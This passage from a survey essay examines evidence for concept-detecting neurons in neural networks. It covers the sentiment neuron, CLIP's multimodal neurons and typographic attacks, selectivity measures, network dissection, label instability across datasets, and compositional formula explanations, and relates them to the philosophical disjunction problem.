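The strongest case for a single unit in an artificial network comes from a network trained on text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. A recurrent network reads text one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. This network's state had 4,096 units.

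Radford and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews using the final state, with a penalty that favours relying on few units. One unit stood out. On IMDB film reviews, its activations fell into two clearly separated groups, and a single threshold on them classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Half the test reviews are positive, so giving the same answer every time would score 50%. Freiesleben's complaint that units credited with concepts often coincide with them only weakly is fair for the cat neuron but not for this unit.

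Adding the other 4,095 units to a classifier that already has the sentiment neuron raises its accuracy by only 0.58 points. Radford and colleagues inferred that almost everything the model retains about sentiment is in this one neuron's value. The small gain doesn't show this, because the other units would add just as little if they carried the same information spread across them. Testing the claim requires training a classifier on the 4,095 units without the sentiment neuron. If its accuracy stayed near 92%, the neuron would be a convenient place to read sentiment but not the only one.

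Even that would test only the classifier, which the researchers added and the language model does not use. To learn whether the language model depends on the neuron, they would have to disable it inside the model.

Radford and colleagues intervened on the model by fixing the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the model wrote new reviews. With the unit at 1, the model produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!". At −1, it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money. This is direct evidence that later computation depends on the unit in a way that matches its label. There was no such evidence for the cat neuron or the Aniston cells.

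The effect was uneven, and some of the negative reviews contained cheerful sentences, one of which began "Great little item". Radford and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the training data, which contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. They show samples but give no success rate, and they don't compare the effect with that of forcing another unit. The samples support the claim that the neuron influences sentiment, but they don't establish how much of the model's handling of sentiment depends on it.

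The label could also be more precise. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment, and they suspect that on long documents the model concentrates on the last few sentences. A bad review that ends on a kind word may therefore produce a positive activation. This would be an error if the unit estimates the reviewer's verdict, but it could be correct if the unit estimates the tone of the latest sentences. The unit gets 7.7% of IMDB reviews wrong, and we can't call these errors misrepresentations until we have decided between the two labels. The domain also matters, since on a test of opinions outside reviews, even the model's full state did no better than other methods that learned from unlabelled text.

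The sentiment neuron became a standard example in the research literature of a concept in a single unit. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) place the finding among early studies that linked individual neurons to sentiment, syntax, bias or particular sequences of tokens. They note that many of these studies checked their findings by intervention, but critics doubted that anyone could explain a large model as the sum of its neurons. Those critics have little to object to in the neuron as an account of sentiment. However, it is weak evidence about the rest of the model, since Radford and colleagues found it by looking for the one property that matters most in a product review.

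### CLIP's multimodal neurons

CLIP is an OpenAI system trained to match images from the internet with their captions. One part processes images and another processes text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the last convolutional layer of the image part and found units that reminded them of the Halle Berry cell. The best-known unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders and a picture of the word "spider". A person detector in the older model InceptionV1 responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn ones or to text.

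In a sample of 50 neurons, Goh and colleagues judged 76% interpretable (with a margin of error from 64% to 88%), 18% polysemantic, and 6% neither. But they avoided the term "concept neuron", which neuroscientists have used for cells like the Halle Berry one, because it might encourage people to read too much into the units. Instead, they compared the units to topics. The press was less cautious. The Decoder, for example, titled its article *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

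A neuron's weaker activations justify caution about naming it after whatever activates it most. One neuron in CLIP responds most strongly to Donald Trump, in photographs, caricatures and effigies. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump, but this figure measures precision at a very high threshold, not recall. Images of his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated the neuron less strongly, and its activation fell below zero for rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. Goh and colleagues describe such a neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is the highest peak.

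Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images for an East Africa neuron. Its strongest activations were for flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which are much more common, mostly related to people's ethnicity. Someone who labelled the neuron from its top images would call it a region detector and miss what it usually responds to. This mistake could matter a great deal if later layers use the medium activations, because a classifier might then be responding to ethnicity through a neuron with a harmless geographical name.

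Some evidence suggests that CLIP's neurons are useful as well as recognisable. Goh and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier that used only about three neurons per category, and its top five guesses included the correct category 56.4% of the time. That is poor by modern standards but far above chance for 1,000 categories. However, this classifier, like the sentiment classifier, was added to the model. OpenAI's announcement, *Multimodal neurons*, also describes simplifying one step of the computation and then inspecting how a written caption weights the neurons. This method is closer to CLIP's own procedure.

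The announcement reports that the researchers found no San Francisco neuron, although CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. The information didn't divide neatly into units such as "California" and "city" either. CLIP also represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons, rather than with one neuron each. A list of its interpretable neurons would therefore leave out some of what it can recognise.

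Because CLIP responds to written words, adding text to an image can make CLIP misclassify it. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. With the word "iPod" overlaid eight times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI also used a neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Dollar signs on a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Handwritten notes in real photographs often caused misclassifications too.

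OpenAI says the second attack works because the dollar signs force the finance neuron to fire. That is plausible, but writing on a picture changes many activations at once, so the wrong answer alone doesn't show that this neuron caused it. A cleaner test would leave the dollar signs in the picture and hold the finance neuron at its value for an ordinary dog. If CLIP's answer changed back to "dog", the neuron would be responsible for the error.

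The attacks do show that responding to both a thing and its name isn't enough for having a concept of the thing. In Freiesleben's functional sense, understanding what an iPod is includes knowing that writing "iPod" on a meerkat doesn't make the meerkat an iPod. Researchers had treated a response across photographs, drawings and text as a sign of abstraction, but in CLIP the same response lets a word stand in for the object it names.

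The neuron may not be at fault, though. The Halle Berry cell also responded to her written name, and nobody suggests that the patient confused the name with the woman. Other cells can distinguish the two. CLIP also has neurons that respond to features of text itself, but in these attacks any information it had about the difference did not determine its answer. The response may also be reasonable for a model trained to match images with captions, because an image with "iPod" written across it may well have a caption about iPods. If the unit represents a topic that captions might mention, its response to the meerkat picture was correct, and the mistake was to label the unit with the name of an object.

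### Selectivity measures that disagree

Each of the four studies measured selectivity in its own way, so their scores aren't comparable. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same units. They recorded how AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, responded to 721,536 photographs it classified correctly. Unit 1199 in one of AlexNet's later layers seems at first to detect Monarch butterflies.

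| Measure | What it compares | Score for unit 1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-60 precision | Monarchs among the 60 most activating images | 0.98 |
| CCMAS | Average activation on Monarchs and on everything else | 0.92 |
| Recall at the top-60 threshold | Monarchs in the top 60, out of all Monarchs | 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness | Recall minus the share of other images that also pass, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
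| Precision at that best threshold | Monarchs among all the images that pass | about 0.01 |

Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if its top-60 precision was above 0.75. This unit passes easily, since 59 of its top 60 images are Monarchs. But the collection contains 1,241 Monarchs, and 72 of them don't activate the unit at all. An activation threshold low enough to include most of the Monarchs also includes tens of thousands of other images, because only about one in 580 of the photographs shows a Monarch.

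CCMAS, short for class-conditional mean activity selectivity, misleads for a different reason. With μ_A as the average activation on the class and μ_¬A as the average on all other images, it is

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A)

A score of 0.92 means that the unit's average activation for Monarchs is 24 times its average for other images. But nearly 600,000 images leave unit 1199 at exactly zero, which lowers the second average even if some of the remaining 120,000 activate the unit strongly. Gale and colleagues examined 2,239 units in AlexNet's next layer. Of these, 1,487 scored above 0.9 on CCMAS, but only 14 had a top-60 precision above 0.9. Anyone who relied on CCMAS would conclude that most of the layer is highly selective.

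Gale and colleagues also tested the images that programs generate to excite a unit. They showed people a panel of 100 such images for each unit and asked whether the images had an object in common. Fewer than 5% of the panels for hidden units got a yes from at least 80% of viewers. Even for those panels, the object viewers named often differed from the one identified by the other measures. Everyone who saw one panel thought it showed dogs, and the unit's most activating photograph was of a retriever, but the unit's highest CCMAS score was for computer monitors.

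Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. A modest standard would require some threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. They concluded that none of the hidden units they examined should be called an "object detector". Bowers and colleagues had earlier found perfectly selective units in small recurrent networks that had to remember several words at once. These units responded more strongly to every word in their category than to any word outside it. One explanation is that overlapping patterns for several words would blend together, so the network needs separate units. AlexNet processes one picture at a time and has no such need, although the networks also differ greatly in size.

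The conclusion about AlexNet depends on the labels that Gale and colleagues tried, which were mainly ImageNet's own categories. They suggest that unit 1199 responds to some unidentified feature that is more common in Monarch butterflies than in other things. If that feature is, for example, a pattern of orange patches with black borders, the unit may detect the pattern very well even though it detects the butterfly poorly. Testing this would require images in which people have labelled patterns, parts and colours as well as whole objects.

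## How network dissection names a neuron

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a collection of this kind, called Broden, and used it to label neurons automatically. Broden merges several sets of photographs in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials. Labels for scenes and textures apply to whole images, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden covers 1,197 concepts, each corresponding to an English word.

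Network dissection treats each neuron as an attempt to outline one concept. It then measures how well the neuron outlines each of the 1,197.

### From activations to a label

A program runs the network on every Broden image and records the neuron's activation at every position. It then sets a threshold T so that 0.5% of these activations lie above it. Each neuron gets its own threshold, so every neuron is "active" over roughly the same share of the collection.

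A channel's grid of activations is coarser than the photograph, so the program enlarges it to the photograph's size by interpolation. It marks the pixels where the enlarged activation reaches T. If M(x) is the marked region in image x, and L_c(x) is the region labelled with concept c, the neuron's score for c is

IoU(c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The vertical bars count pixels and the sums run over images. Because the program adds up the pixels before dividing, perfect overlap in a few images is not enough to give a neuron its label. The sums include only images that have at least one label of the same category as c. Otherwise, a neuron that detects stripes would get a lower score for responding to striped things in photographs whose textures nobody had labelled.

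The concept with the highest score becomes the neuron's label if the score exceeds 0.04. Suppose that, over the whole collection, a neuron's mask covers 400 pixels, the concept's region covers 600, and they overlap on 40. The union is 400 + 600 − 40 = 960 pixels, so the score is 40/960, or about 0.042. The neuron gets the label, although 90% of its mask lies outside the concept's region and the mask misses 93% of that region.

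### What a score of 0.04 means

Freiesleben objects that the threshold is surprisingly low and that Bau and colleagues don't justify it. He adds that even their best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3. These numbers look worse than they are, because IoU combines two quantities. Let P be the share of the neuron's active area that lies on the concept (precision) and R the share of the concept's area that the neuron covers (recall). Then

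1/IoU = 1/P + 1/R − 1

In the example, precision (P) is 1/10 and recall (R) is 1/15, so 1/IoU is 10 + 15 − 1 = 24. A low IoU can come from poor precision, poor recall or both, and the fixed size of the mask often makes good recall impossible.

Suppose a concept covers 5% of all pixels and, for simplicity, that every image enters the sums. A neuron active on 0.5% of the pixels can cover at most a tenth of that concept, so its IoU can't exceed 0.1, even if it fires only on the concept. To reach an IoU of 0.04, the neuron needs 42% of its active area on the concept, compared with 5% for a randomly placed mask. Even the neuron in the worked example does much better than chance. If its 400 active pixels are 0.5% of the collection, the collection has 80,000 pixels and the concept covers 0.75% of them. A random mask of the same size would overlap the concept on about 3 pixels, compared with the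 neuron's 40.

So the same threshold requires a precision of 42% for one concept and 10% for another, and it excludes some concepts altogether. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, even a neuron that fired only on that concept would score below 0.04, since 0.5/12.5 = 0.04. This matters most for colours. Eleven colour names divide all the pixels between them, so an average colour covers about 9%, and its best possible score is about 0.055. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels can't pass either, because the mask is too large for it.

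The arithmetic makes a low score weak evidence against a neuron, but it doesn't make a passing score strong evidence for the label. Bau and colleagues mainly used the scores to compare networks, and they report that other thresholds changed the number of labelled neurons but not the ranking of the networks. A lenient threshold is reasonable for that purpose, but saying what a particular neuron detects also requires its precision and recall.

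In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the extended version of the paper, a classifier built on a dissected network labelled a photograph of gardening as "cutting vegetables". Zhou and colleagues attribute the error to a table neuron that wrongly detected the ground as a table. That explanation assumes the neuron represents tables. If much of its active area lies outside tables, firing on the ground may be normal for it, and the neuron's "table" label may be wrong.

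### What Bau and colleagues found

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images for each neuron in an AlexNet they had trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. They highlighted the regions that activated the neuron most strongly and asked whether a phrase described most of them. For 194 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted a description that people had written in an earlier study. For these neurons, raters accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early neurons respond to.

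Zhou and colleagues also report that, in the last layer, raters accepted 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels. All these figures concern the regions where a neuron is most active, so, like any page of top examples, they don't show whether the label fits when the neuron is less active.

Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning how many different concepts appear as labels. ResNet had the most among the networks they tested, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects in it. A network trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer produced many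 more unique detectors, but widening it further added few.

According to Freiesleben, even ResNet's neurons matched only about a quarter of Broden's concepts, and only a small fraction of its neurons passed the threshold for any concept. That fraction can't be worked out from the number of unique detectors, because several neurons with the same label count as one detector.

Many neurons share a label. Freiesleben reports that up to 37 of ResNet's neurons matched "airplane". Calling one of them the network's airplane concept would require a reason to prefer it to the other 36. They may be near copies, or each may respond to a different view or part of an airplane. Zhou and colleagues observed that detectors for the same category vary in the appearance they respond to, even within one network, and a shared label doesn't show this variation.

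### The rotation test

The scores could still be an artefact of searching through 1,197 concepts. Perhaps any direction in a layer's activation space would match one of them, which would leave no reason to single out neurons. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that single neurons were no more interpretable than random mixes of neurons. Bau and colleagues tested this claim by rotating a layer's activation space.

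"Network Dissection" replaced the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random, mutually perpendicular mixes of them. If f(x) is the layer's list of activations and g is the rest of the network, the original output is g(f(x)). The rotated layer is r = Qf(x), where Q is a random rotation matrix. Computing g(Qᵀr) undoes the rotation and gives exactly the original output, so the rotated layer contains the same information as the original.

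Dissecting the rotated layer nevertheless produced 80% fewer unique detectors, meaning that the mixes of neurons matched far fewer human concepts than the neurons did. With partial rotations, the number of detectors fell as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number dropped in both. They also retrained the later layers of a scene network on the rotated activations. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation, so it could use the mixes about as well as the neurons.

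This is the best evidence in the two papers that a neuron's label reflects something about the network. If labels came only from having many concepts to choose from, the random mixes of neurons would have received about as many labels as the neurons did. However, Bau and colleagues compared neurons with random directions, each a mix of 256 neurons, which is a weak baseline. Carefully chosen directions might match concepts better than neurons do.

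The result also depends on the architecture. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the test on three networks trained to recognise objects. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the output of each block of layers, rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units. In a ResNet-50 trained without this ReLU, the number stayed about the same. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no nonlinear function at that point, the number increased. The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary one, both before and after rotation.

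Godfrey and colleagues explain the difference by what ReLU does to a mix of neurons. Suppose two neurons have sums of 1 and −1. Applying ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating that by 45° gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. A rotation before ReLU is therefore not equivalent to one after it. The order makes no difference only for changes that reorder the neurons or rescale them by positive amounts, and these keep each neuron separate. Where no nonlinear function is applied, as in a transformer's residual stream, no set of axes is special. The rotation test therefore supports labelling individual neurons in layers like AlexNet's, but not individual entries in every list of numbers inside a network.

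### What the label leaves out

A neuron can pass the threshold for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues label it with only the best match. One neuron in GoogLeNet responds to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets, so a single label covers only one of the two things each neuron responds to. Later researchers have combined several concepts into a logical formula to describe more of what a neuron responds to.

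The right concept may also be missing from Broden. Zhou and colleagues give the example of "the corner of a room", which a neuron might detect but Broden has no label for. A neuron that detects the legs of wooden stools might score too low on "chair" to get any label. If it scored high enough, readers would take it for a chair detector. In one of AlexNet's layers, people described a neuron as responding to windows, while the closest match in Broden was the texture "chequered". Both descriptions may approximate a pattern that Broden has no label for.

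An experiment on retraining gives another reason to distrust object labels. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects and trained it further on scenes. Of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their label and 117 changed, including one that went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. For 96 of the neurons that changed, the old and new concepts were alike in shape, texture or colour, while for only 13 were they similar kinds of object. This suggests that many neurons respond to a visual appearance, and that the label names whichever object has that appearance in the current photographs. The old labels weren't necessarily wrong, though, because the further training altered these neurons.

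The mask also discards every activation below the top 0.5%. When Zhou and colleagues tried looser thresholds, more neurons received labels for colours and textures. A neuron they describe as sensitive to paintings and another they describe as sensitive to horses were both labelled "brown". This is partly because looser thresholds produce larger masks, which can match larger regions, and colours cover a lot of pixels. Zhou and colleagues prefer the strict threshold because it separates the two neurons. But as with CLIP's East Africa neuron, later layers may also use the weaker activations. Network dissection can't show whether they do, because it never changes a neuron's activations.

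### Labels that change with the photographs

Dissecting the same neuron with different photographs can give it a different name. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) dissected a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of Broden. In one late layer, 123 neurons passed the 0.04 threshold on both sets. Roughly half of these got very different labels from the two sets (60 according to the paper's main text, 69 according to its appendix).

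| Neuron | Label from ADE20k (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV monitor (0.086) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two rows as agreement and the other three as disagreement. Neuron 257's Pascal score is among the highest they found, so someone who had only the Pascal result would have called it an unusually good bus detector.

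Polysemantic neurons might explain the disagreements. Neuron 239, for example, could respond to both pool tables and horses, and each collection could reveal one of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 neurons in the appendix scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. This isn't conclusive, because a neuron can score below the threshold for a concept just because the concept is rare. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. If a dog fills 4% of the picture on average, dogs cover 0.02% of ADE20k's pixels, and even a perfect dog detector could score no more than 0.04. A neuron that responds strongly to dogs would probably fail on ADE20k and might pass on Pascal.

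The two sets also show the same things differently. Pascal's bedrooms tend to be close views of a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend choosing photographs that resemble the network's training data. They estimated the resemblance by retraining the network's last layer on each set to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions on 75.7% of ADE20k's images and 63.7% of Pascal's. By this measure, the ADE20k labels better describe what the neurons do on ordinary scenes, though neither set is a close match. The Pascal labels may still be more useful for running the network on pictures like Pascal's.

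Using directions instead of neurons doesn't remove the problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear probes for 32 concepts on each of the two sets and took the direction each probe learned. The probes detected the concepts well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For "rock" the similarity was slightly negative. Two researchers using different sets could therefore report almost unrelated directions as the network's direction for rocks.

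### MILAN and CLIP-Dissect

Two methods from 2022 replace Broden's fixed list with a more open vocabulary. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced MILAN in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. They asked people to describe the image regions that most activated a large number of neurons, and trained a captioning model on the answers. For a new neuron with most active regions E, MILAN looks for the description d with the highest value of

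log p(d | E) − log p(d)

in simplified form. The first term favours descriptions that suit the regions. The second penalises phrases that are common for all neurons, so that "animals" doesn't win where "dogs' faces" would fit. The result can be a phrase, such as one for the corner of a room, that Broden lacks.

Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect labels neurons using a set of unlabelled images and any list of words, without outlined regions or written descriptions. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image, and a neuron's label is the word whose scores across the images best match the neuron's activations. Adding a concept only requires adding a word to the list.

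MILAN and CLIP-Dissect still depend on the images that researchers choose. If a collection has no images of horses, neither method can show that a neuron responds to them. MILAN also starts from the most active regions, so it ignores weaker activations, as network dissection does. Its captioning model learned from what people chose to mention. CLIP-Dissect relies on CLIP to identify what an image shows. Written words in an image can cause CLIP to misidentify it, so CLIP-Dissect could give a neuron that responds to printed words the name of an object.

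## Naming a neuron with a logical formula

Network dissection gives each neuron one label, but for many neurons no single label fits well. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept network dissection's masks and IoU scores but let the label be a logical formula that combines Broden's labels using OR, AND and NOT. For example, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers every pixel labelled water or river, except the blue ones.

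### How the search builds a formula

Mu and Andreas had 1,105 labels to choose from. There are about 12 billion ways to join three of them with OR, AND and AND NOT, too many to score for every neuron, so they used beam search. The search starts with the best single labels, extends each with every other label and every connective, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU. It then extends those ten in the same way until the formulas reach the maximum length.

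The invented numbers below illustrate part of such a search, run on a neuron whose mask covers 1,000 pixels. No pixel has both the "water" and the "river" label.

| Formula | Pixels in its region | Of these, in the mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 2,000 | 300 | 0.111 |
| river | 800 | 150 | 0.091 |
| water OR river | 2,800 | 450 | 0.134 |
| water AND NOT blue | 800 | 250 | 0.161 |
| (water AND NOT blue) OR river | 1,600 | 400 | 0.182 |
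| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1,300 | 390 | 0.204 |

Excluding blue pixels from "water" raises the score more than adding "river" does, because most of the blue water lies outside the mask.

A program that kept only one formula at each step would choose "water AND NOT blue" and then reach 0.182. It would miss the formula that scores 0.204, because it can only add to the end of a formula, not change the beginning. Keeping ten formulas makes this mistake less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

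### What the formulas matched

Mu and Andreas examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels, and longer formulas added little more. Some rise is unsurprising, since a program that allows longer formulas can still return the shorter one.

The formula corrects a misleading name for some neurons. Neuron 106 has the single label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-label formula has an IoU of 0.17. The formula includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, so the neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

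The formulas also distinguish neurons that had shared a label. Fifteen neurons had the single label "pool table", but no two had the same ten-label formula. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that the neurons are specialised, but it is weak evidence. With billions of formulas available, even two nearly identical neurons would probably get slightly different ones.

They then inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand and judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 40 (31%) fired for at least some unrelated ones. Of the 88, 50 had formulas whose words clearly belong together, such as words for towers or bathrooms, 10 had formulas that narrow a concept with AND NOT, and 28 had formulas that look like arbitrary lists. One of those 28 had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas interpret this neuron as a detector of vertical rails, which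 Broden has no label for. Going by the words alone, fewer than half of the 128 formulas are coherent, so the 69% also depends on what people could see in the photographs.

### Language inference and copy-paste tests

Mu and Andreas also studied a network trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The basic concepts here were mostly simple facts about words, such as whether the hypothesis contains "nobody". They counted a neuron as active if its activation was above zero. Many neurons matched crude shortcuts. One pushed the network towards "contradiction" when the word "man" appeared in the premise but not in the hypothesis.

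For each neuron, Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activated it. Accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with better-fitting formulas in the image classifier (a correlation of 0.31), but lower in the language network (−0.60). They explain that rules about individual words are too simple for real inference, so a neuron that fits such a rule well probably reflects a shortcut.

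That is plausible, but IoU is a poor guide to interpretability here, because these neurons fire at very different rates. A formula that is true of every sentence pair has an IoU equal to the share of pairs on which the neuron fires. Mu and Andreas called one neuron's function unclear, yet its formula, which required little more than a noun in the premise, scored 0.586. The neuron sensitive to "man" scored only 0.123. Part of the negative correlation may therefore reflect how often neurons fire.

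The copy-paste tests are better evidence, because they use the formulas to predict what the network will do with altered inputs. Mu and Andreas chose neurons with strong connections to an output category and edited inputs to activate or silence them:

- A neuron for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to "swimming hole". Making the water in a photograph blue changed the answer to "grotto".
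- A neuron that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room".
- Given that three women are preparing a meal, the hypothesis "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" is neither entailed nor contradicted. The language network answered "contradiction", as its "nobody" neuron would suggest.

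Mu and Andreas selected these examples and don't give an overall success rate. The igloo worked at many sizes and positions, but pasting a cradle into a street to produce "fire escape" was less reliable. As with the typographic attacks on CLIP, correctly predicting the new answer doesn't show that the chosen neuron caused it. Blue water also misled several other networks, even though their neurons weren't used to choose the edit. Mu and Andreas attribute this to biases in the training data. The igloo didn't mislead the other networks, which fits better with a quirk specific to the network they examined.

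### Formulas for weaker activations

Mu and Andreas's image formulas describe only a neuron's strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and found a separate three-label formula for each range. Neuron 455 in a ResNet-18 responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Neuron 368's formulas are about windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

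The lowest range had the highest average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest range. But large regions overlap by chance, so a mask and a formula that each cover a random half of the pixels have an IoU of about 0.33. The lowest range's formulas were also usually lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues found similar formulas in every range of untrained networks, so they treat them as defaults that the search returns when activations are effectively random. These defaults made up 93% of formulas in the lowest range, 37% in the next and at most 1% in the top three.

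La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of neurons respond to unrelated concepts in at least one of the five ranges, though they warn that this count is subjective. The figure is much higher than Mu and Andreas's 31%, but it counts a neuron if any of its five ranges contains unrelated concepts. If each range independently had a 31% chance of containing them, 84% of neurons would be counted. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones.

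### Finding the best formula

Beam search does not guarantee the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) introduced an algorithm that always finds the highest-scoring formula within fixed rules about length and how labels combine. For each partial formula, it calculates an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach. If this limit is below a score that another formula is certain to reach, the algorithm discards the partial formula and all its extensions. The search takes about 96 minutes per neuron on Broden, roughly as long as an ordinary beam search.

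Beam search with a beam size of five and formulas of up to three labels missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. These figures come from Broden, where labels often overlap, and the misses include some ties between formulas that joined their labels differently.

Among the ResNet neurons whose formula changed, the average IoU rose only from 0.073 to 0.077. But even a tiny improvement can change what the name suggests. For neuron 39, beam search found "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", with a score of 0.0435. The best-scoring formula is "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", at 0.0466. A reader would probably call the neuron a bedding detector after seeing the first formula and polysemantic after seeing the second. The guarantee that no permitted formula overlaps better with the mask doesn't show which formula better describes what the neuron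 computes.

### One concept, two concepts or a record of errors

Neuron 21 in Mu and Andreas's ResNet has the single label "bookcase", with an IoU of 0.063. Its three-label formula, "bookcase OR fire station OR book", scores 0.098. The formula is the same whether the neuron represents one concept that covers all these things, represents separate concepts of books and fire stations, or is a bookcase detector that wrongly responds to some fire stations.

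Philosophers know this difficulty as the disjunction problem, and Jerry Fodor's answer to it is one of the best known. It arises for causal theories of meaning, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal theories of mental content* (2010), start from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. The argument runs as follows:

1. A mental symbol means whatever causes it to occur.
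2. Dogs cause the symbol X.
3. Foxes seen at dusk sometimes cause X too.
4. So X means "dog or fox at dusk".
5. A fox at dusk is a dog or a fox at dusk, so applying X to it is correct. The same reasoning covers any other cause of X, so nobody can ever misapply X.
6. But people do misapply their concepts, so the theory in step 1 is wrong or incomplete.

Treating a neuron's formula as its concept repeats step 4. If neuron 21 means "bookcase OR fire station OR book", it is right whenever it fires on a fire station. The search even tends to add a neuron's regular mistakes to its meaning. Suppose a formula has intersection I and union U, and a new label that doesn't overlap with it covers a pixels inside the neuron's mask and b pixels outside. Joining the label with OR gives a score of

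(I + a) / (U + b)

which is higher than I/U whenever a/b is greater than I/U. Starting from neuron 21's 0.063, a new label raises the score if just 6% of its region lies in the mask. That is well above the 0.5% expected by chance, but an error that the neuron makes on 6% of the region would meet the condition too.

Fodor's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to 1987, is asymmetric dependence. Foxes cause X only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing X, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause X even if foxes didn't. X therefore means "dog", and applying it to a fox is an error. However, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, on The Brains Blog, reports that several philosophers told its author that nobody has ever properly solved the problem.

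One could adapt Fodor's idea to neuron 21 by editing its incoming weights. If removing its response to bookcases also removed its response to fire stations, but not the other way round, the response to fire stations would look like an error. If edits could remove either response without the other, the neuron would seem to combine two concepts. If removing either response always removed the other, both might depend on a shared pattern, such as rows of upright rectangles. Mu and Andreas did not run such a test.

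It would also help to know what later layers do when the neuron fires. The igloo test gives some evidence, since the network treated a corridor with an igloo in it as a clean room. That looks like an error, although the same neuron may help the network recognise real igloos.

### Why a longer formula can explain less

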